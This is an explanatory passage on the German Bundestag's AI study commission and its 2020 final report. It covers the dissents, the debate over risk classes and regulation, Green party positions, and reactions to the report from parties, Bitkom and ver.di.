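The members chose "human-centred AI" as their guiding idea, meaning that AI should above all serve people's well-being and dignity, benefit society, and preserve or even strengthen people's control over their own lives and decisions. In the Bundestag's English summary of the report, they connected this idea to the economy through trust. They argued that people who trust AI will accept it, that companies will then succeed with it, and that Europe will not have to live with AI built on other fundamental values.

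Christmann had also argued from trust in 2018, and in February 2019 she had called for "AI made in Europe", a phrase the commission used too. But the SPD had also liked the European values in the Green motion, so the shared wording is weak evidence of Green influence. Hardly anyone on the commission could have objected to AI that serves human dignity, but the members disagreed about which rules should follow from that principle.

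### Who dissented from the summary

The summary has seven chapters of selected recommendations. Its footnotes record three dissents from them:

| Chapter of the summary | Other passage covered | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recommendations on law in the general report | CDU/CSU: eight members of parliament and six experts |
| Business and work | None | The Left: Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo |
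| People and society | Recommendations on media markets in the media group's report | CDU/CSU: the same eight members of parliament and four experts |

No Green signed any of the three dissents, but this does not show that the Greens agreed with every chapter of the full report. The other 68 dissents concern parts of the report outside these chapters, and the summary does not show how many of them, if any, the Greens signed. A member could also accept a short recommendation in the summary and still reject the longer chapter it is based on.

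Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly Jungle World, reported that all the parliamentary groups approved the final report except The Left, which abstained. The Greens therefore voted in favour, but this does not show that they agreed with the whole report, since the CDU/CSU also voted in favour despite having dissented from two of the seven chapters.

The second CDU/CSU dissent, like the first, did not have the whole group's support. The Bundestag's membership list shows three CDU/CSU experts as full members of the media group: Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow. None of them signed the CDU/CSU dissent from the media recommendations, although Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow had signed the one on data.

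The data chapter is also more favourable to data protection than the business group's 2019 summary, to which the SPD and the Greens had objected. In the final summary, the commission wanted to keep the balance between data protection and innovation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It wanted codes of conduct and certification to clarify how the GDPR applied to AI where companies were unsure. It also wanted a review of these voluntary commitments after five years and, if necessary, laws to replace them. The commission suggested examining whether deliberately identifying people from anonymised data should be a crime.

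This is much closer to what the Greens and the SPD had wanted, and this time the CDU/CSU dissented from the chapter. The footnote does not give its reasons, and the chapter also covers trust centres, data standards and open data, so the CDU/CSU may have objected to one of those instead.

### The dispute over risk classes

The Data Ethics Commission, the government's expert body, had presented its report a year earlier. According to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the commission recommended grouping algorithms into five levels of "criticality", based on how much harm they could do, with different measures for each level. At the fifth level, where the possible harm is unacceptable, the state would ban applications completely or in part.

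Importantly, such a scheme sorts systems into levels first. A company that wanted to sell credit scoring software, for example, would establish the software's level and could then look up the company's duties. People affected by the software could do the same.

The study commission could not agree on the "general and ex ante categorisation" of AI systems. Its summary called the idea controversial among members but did not say who supported or opposed it. Anke Domscheit-Berg of The Left had been one supporter.

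The digital industry association Bitkom set out the case against risk classes in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020). It expected general regulation on this basis to produce overregulation and bureaucracy that would help nobody, and thought this could work against the government's aim of promoting AI. It also complained that the Data Ethics Commission had paid too little attention to the opportunities, in a German debate already driven mostly by fear. The first objection is more serious, because if every system has to be classified, the makers of harmless software also have to show that it is harmless. The complaint about fear is about tone, and a risk class could equally reassure people that a product is safe.

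The project group on work, education and research, in which Christmann sat, made a related argument. In its preliminary findings, published by the Bundestag, the group considered AI too fast-moving and its uses too varied for lawmakers to regulate in detail. It wanted lawmakers to concentrate on the essential conditions and enable others to set standards.

### What the commission recommended instead

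The commission preferred to build on each sector's existing rules. Lawmakers would review these rules and add requirements for AI where its use in a specific case created additional risks. The authorities that already supervised the sector would normally enforce them.

According to the passages from the general report that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the members wanted to avoid placing all AI under suspicion, and therefore to limit binding requirements to high-risk applications. How transparent a system had to be would depend on its criticality in the particular use. They also asked Germany to help turn the European Commission's White Paper on AI into a uniform EU strategy, with certification and approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

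The commission was closer to adopting risk classes here than the word "controversial" suggests. Separating high-risk applications from the rest already creates two classes, and "criticality" was the Data Ethics Commission's own term. The commission's approach mainly lacked a common scale that applied in advance. Without one, authorities in two sectors could judge similar software differently, and a new use might not clearly fall under any authority. Hoffmann adds that the members also could not agree on the SPD's proposal for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms named after the organisations that test German cars.

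Lothar Schröder, the trade unionist among the SPD's experts, nevertheless read the compromise as including some examination in advance. He compared the report with the demands of the service union ver.di and judged that it met the union's demand for a mandatory check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system.

Existing law was also stricter than it might seem, at least for public authorities. The general report explains the reasoning roughly as follows:

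1. The constitution gives people the right to have a court review what the state does to them.
2. Where an official has discretion, the court can review the decision only if it knows the considerations behind it.
3. Neural networks and other learning systems did not reveal such considerations, so authorities could not use them for these decisions.
4. Full automation was possible only where a statute provided for it and prescribed a fixed result once certain conditions were met.

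The law did not yet cover cases where AI merely advises an official. The commission thought the need for a statute depended on how often officials follow the advice. If they nearly always do, the recommendation itself burdens the person concerned. The commission therefore asked for research on how AI recommendations affect human decisions.

The members considered existing liability law basically adequate for damage caused by AI and saw no urgent need for new provisions. But they wanted standards that make processes inside AI systems traceable, so that people can prove what happened.

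### Where the Greens stood

In 2018 the Greens had asked for new liability rules for self-driving cars, so the commission was more cautious than they were on this subject. Their position on risk classes is harder to establish. The graduated rules in their 2018 motion are consistent with both a scale of risk classes and the commission's compromise. In the introduction to their March 2020 questions, printed with the federal government's answer, Christmann and colleagues called for a binding legal framework, including at the European level.

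This puts the Greens closer to the supporters of risk classes than to Bitkom, but it does not commit them to five risk levels or to classifying every system before anyone uses it.

In September 2020, the governing groups tabled a motion on the European White Paper without waiting for the commission's recommendations, which they noted were due that autumn. They asked for "future-proof" regulation that would allow highly valued start-ups to remain in Europe. This part of the motion began with the concern that companies might leave, whereas the commission, at least in its guiding idea, started from people's rights and dignity. However, the governing groups and the commission both wanted to keep AI businesses in Europe and treated regulation as a European matter.

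The timing is a little awkward for the coalition, because the CDU/CSU and the government had both told the Greens to wait for the study commission. The coalition had a good reason to act in September, since the European Commission was not going to wait for the Bundestag. But in March the Greens had also cited the pace of events as a reason to act.

The EU later adopted risk tiers in its AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems. In a 2025 motion, the Greens called for faster implementation of the Act in Germany and greater digital sovereignty. The digital committee reported on the motion in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

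### The recommendations beside the Green demands of 2018

On most other subjects, the commission's recommendations resembled what the Greens had asked for two years earlier. Many of these ideas were common at the time, so the similarity alone does not show where the commission got them.

| Subject | Greens, November 2018 | Commission, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 100 million euros in 2019 for independent institutes with links across Europe | Far more money, in concert with other European states, and support for European centres |
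| Sustainability | A national "Green IT" strategy and a foundation for social and ecological applications | Better data on AI's energy use, more funding for sustainable IT, and "AI Moonshot Projects" that benefit society |
| Start-ups | Easier access to venture capital | Funding for the growth phase and easier access to public contracts |
| Discrimination | Traceable decisions, ways to challenge them, and more resources for works councils and the anti-discrimination agency | Regular checks of sensitive state decisions, and enough information for people to question a decision |
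| Autonomous weapons | An international ban on lethal systems without meaningful human control | A worldwide ban, pursued in a way that involves as many states as possible |

The two sides agreed most closely on weapons. Tabea Rößner had wanted a clearer commitment in December 2019, and the final summary calls for a ban. The condition about involving many states could still delay one, because the states most interested in such weapons are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

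The commission agreed with the Greens that Germany had to catch up on pay and working conditions for top researchers. Its summary did not name a sum, which makes the advice easier to accept but harder to check. Like the foundation the Greens had proposed, the commission's "Moonshot Projects" would fund useful applications that the market does not yet reward, though the Greens had wanted a permanent institution rather than projects.

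The commission had good reason to request better data on energy use, since the government had been able to tell the Greens little about it in 2019. It also wanted research into how much carbon dioxide AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport, and asked that this research consider reducing consumption as well as using energy more efficiently.

The commission went further than the Greens on discrimination in one respect. It adopted the government group's advice to check officials' final decisions, for example on access to social benefits, as well as the machine's results. The Greens had put more emphasis on letting people and consumer associations go to court.

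The commission also dealt with further training, which the Green motion had left out. It wanted AI courses to follow uniform standards and be open to everyone. The project group on work recommended that people continue to make decisions about staff and that employee representatives have a say throughout the development and use of an AI system. At the group's suggestion, another commission was to examine social security in the next electoral term.

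The summary includes the scheme for releasing patient data that the health group drew up under Christmann's chairmanship. It does not include the right to refuse AI in medical care, although it is only a selection.

### Highly capable AI

In the general report, the members wrote that no AI system came close to human abilities. Scientists disagreed about how close AI could ever come, and the members thought it very unlikely that AI would approach human abilities in the short or medium term. They therefore concentrated on "weak" AI that was already in use or seemed realistic within a few years. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected.

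They left out more capable systems because of this forecast. They did not argue that such systems would be easy to control, and the summary does not discuss losing control of advanced AI. It discusses control only in terms of people's influence over their own lives, personal data and work. The summary's footnotes record no Green objection to this focus, but they would not show a dissent from the general report's chapter on the subject.

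The general report does discuss responsibility. It argues that machines can do more and more without becoming more responsible, because only humans can bear responsibility. It also warns readers not to expect human learning or judgement from AI just because people use those words for it.

### Presentation and reactions

Christmann first had the chance to sum up the results for the Greens on 28 September 2020, a month before publication. The Bundestag's programme gave her and two other speakers fifteen minutes in total, or about five each. A photograph in the Bundestag's image archive (2020) shows her on the podium at 15:16, but the caption does not quote her.

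The Bundestag debated the report in plenary on 5 November. According to its record, Christmann was the sixth of 15 speakers and the first for the Greens, and Danyal Bayaz spoke for them later.

The SPD published its response, Röspel (2020), *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, on the day the commission handed over the report. In it, Röspel recalled that the 38 members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued" for two years. In a statement the same day, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, called the report a mammoth work that gave a unique overview of AI and would remain useful as a reference (Bitkom 2020). Bitkom had attacked the Data Ethics Commission's risk classes in April, and the study commission's decision not to recommend them may have contributed to Bitkom's praise.

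Schröder's comparison with ver.di's demands is more detailed. He found that the report fully matched 15 of the union's 21 positions and partly matched four. The report did not meet the demands for state-supported part-time work during training and for the protection of whistleblowers. Schröder had helped write the report, so he was not a neutral judge, but readers can use his list to check his verdict point by point.

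Hoffmann was much more critical, and wrote that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. This criticism is fair for the digital tax on large platforms, which the media group suggested without explaining how it would work, but less fair for the health group's scheme for patient data.

Petra Sitte explained The Left's abstention in a press release that Hoffmann quotes. She said the report lacked proposals for a different European concept of social and democratic values, and objected that the commission had defined Europe's development only in terms of competition with the United States and China. In 2018 the Greens had warned against a "blind race" with the same two countries, but they voted for the report.
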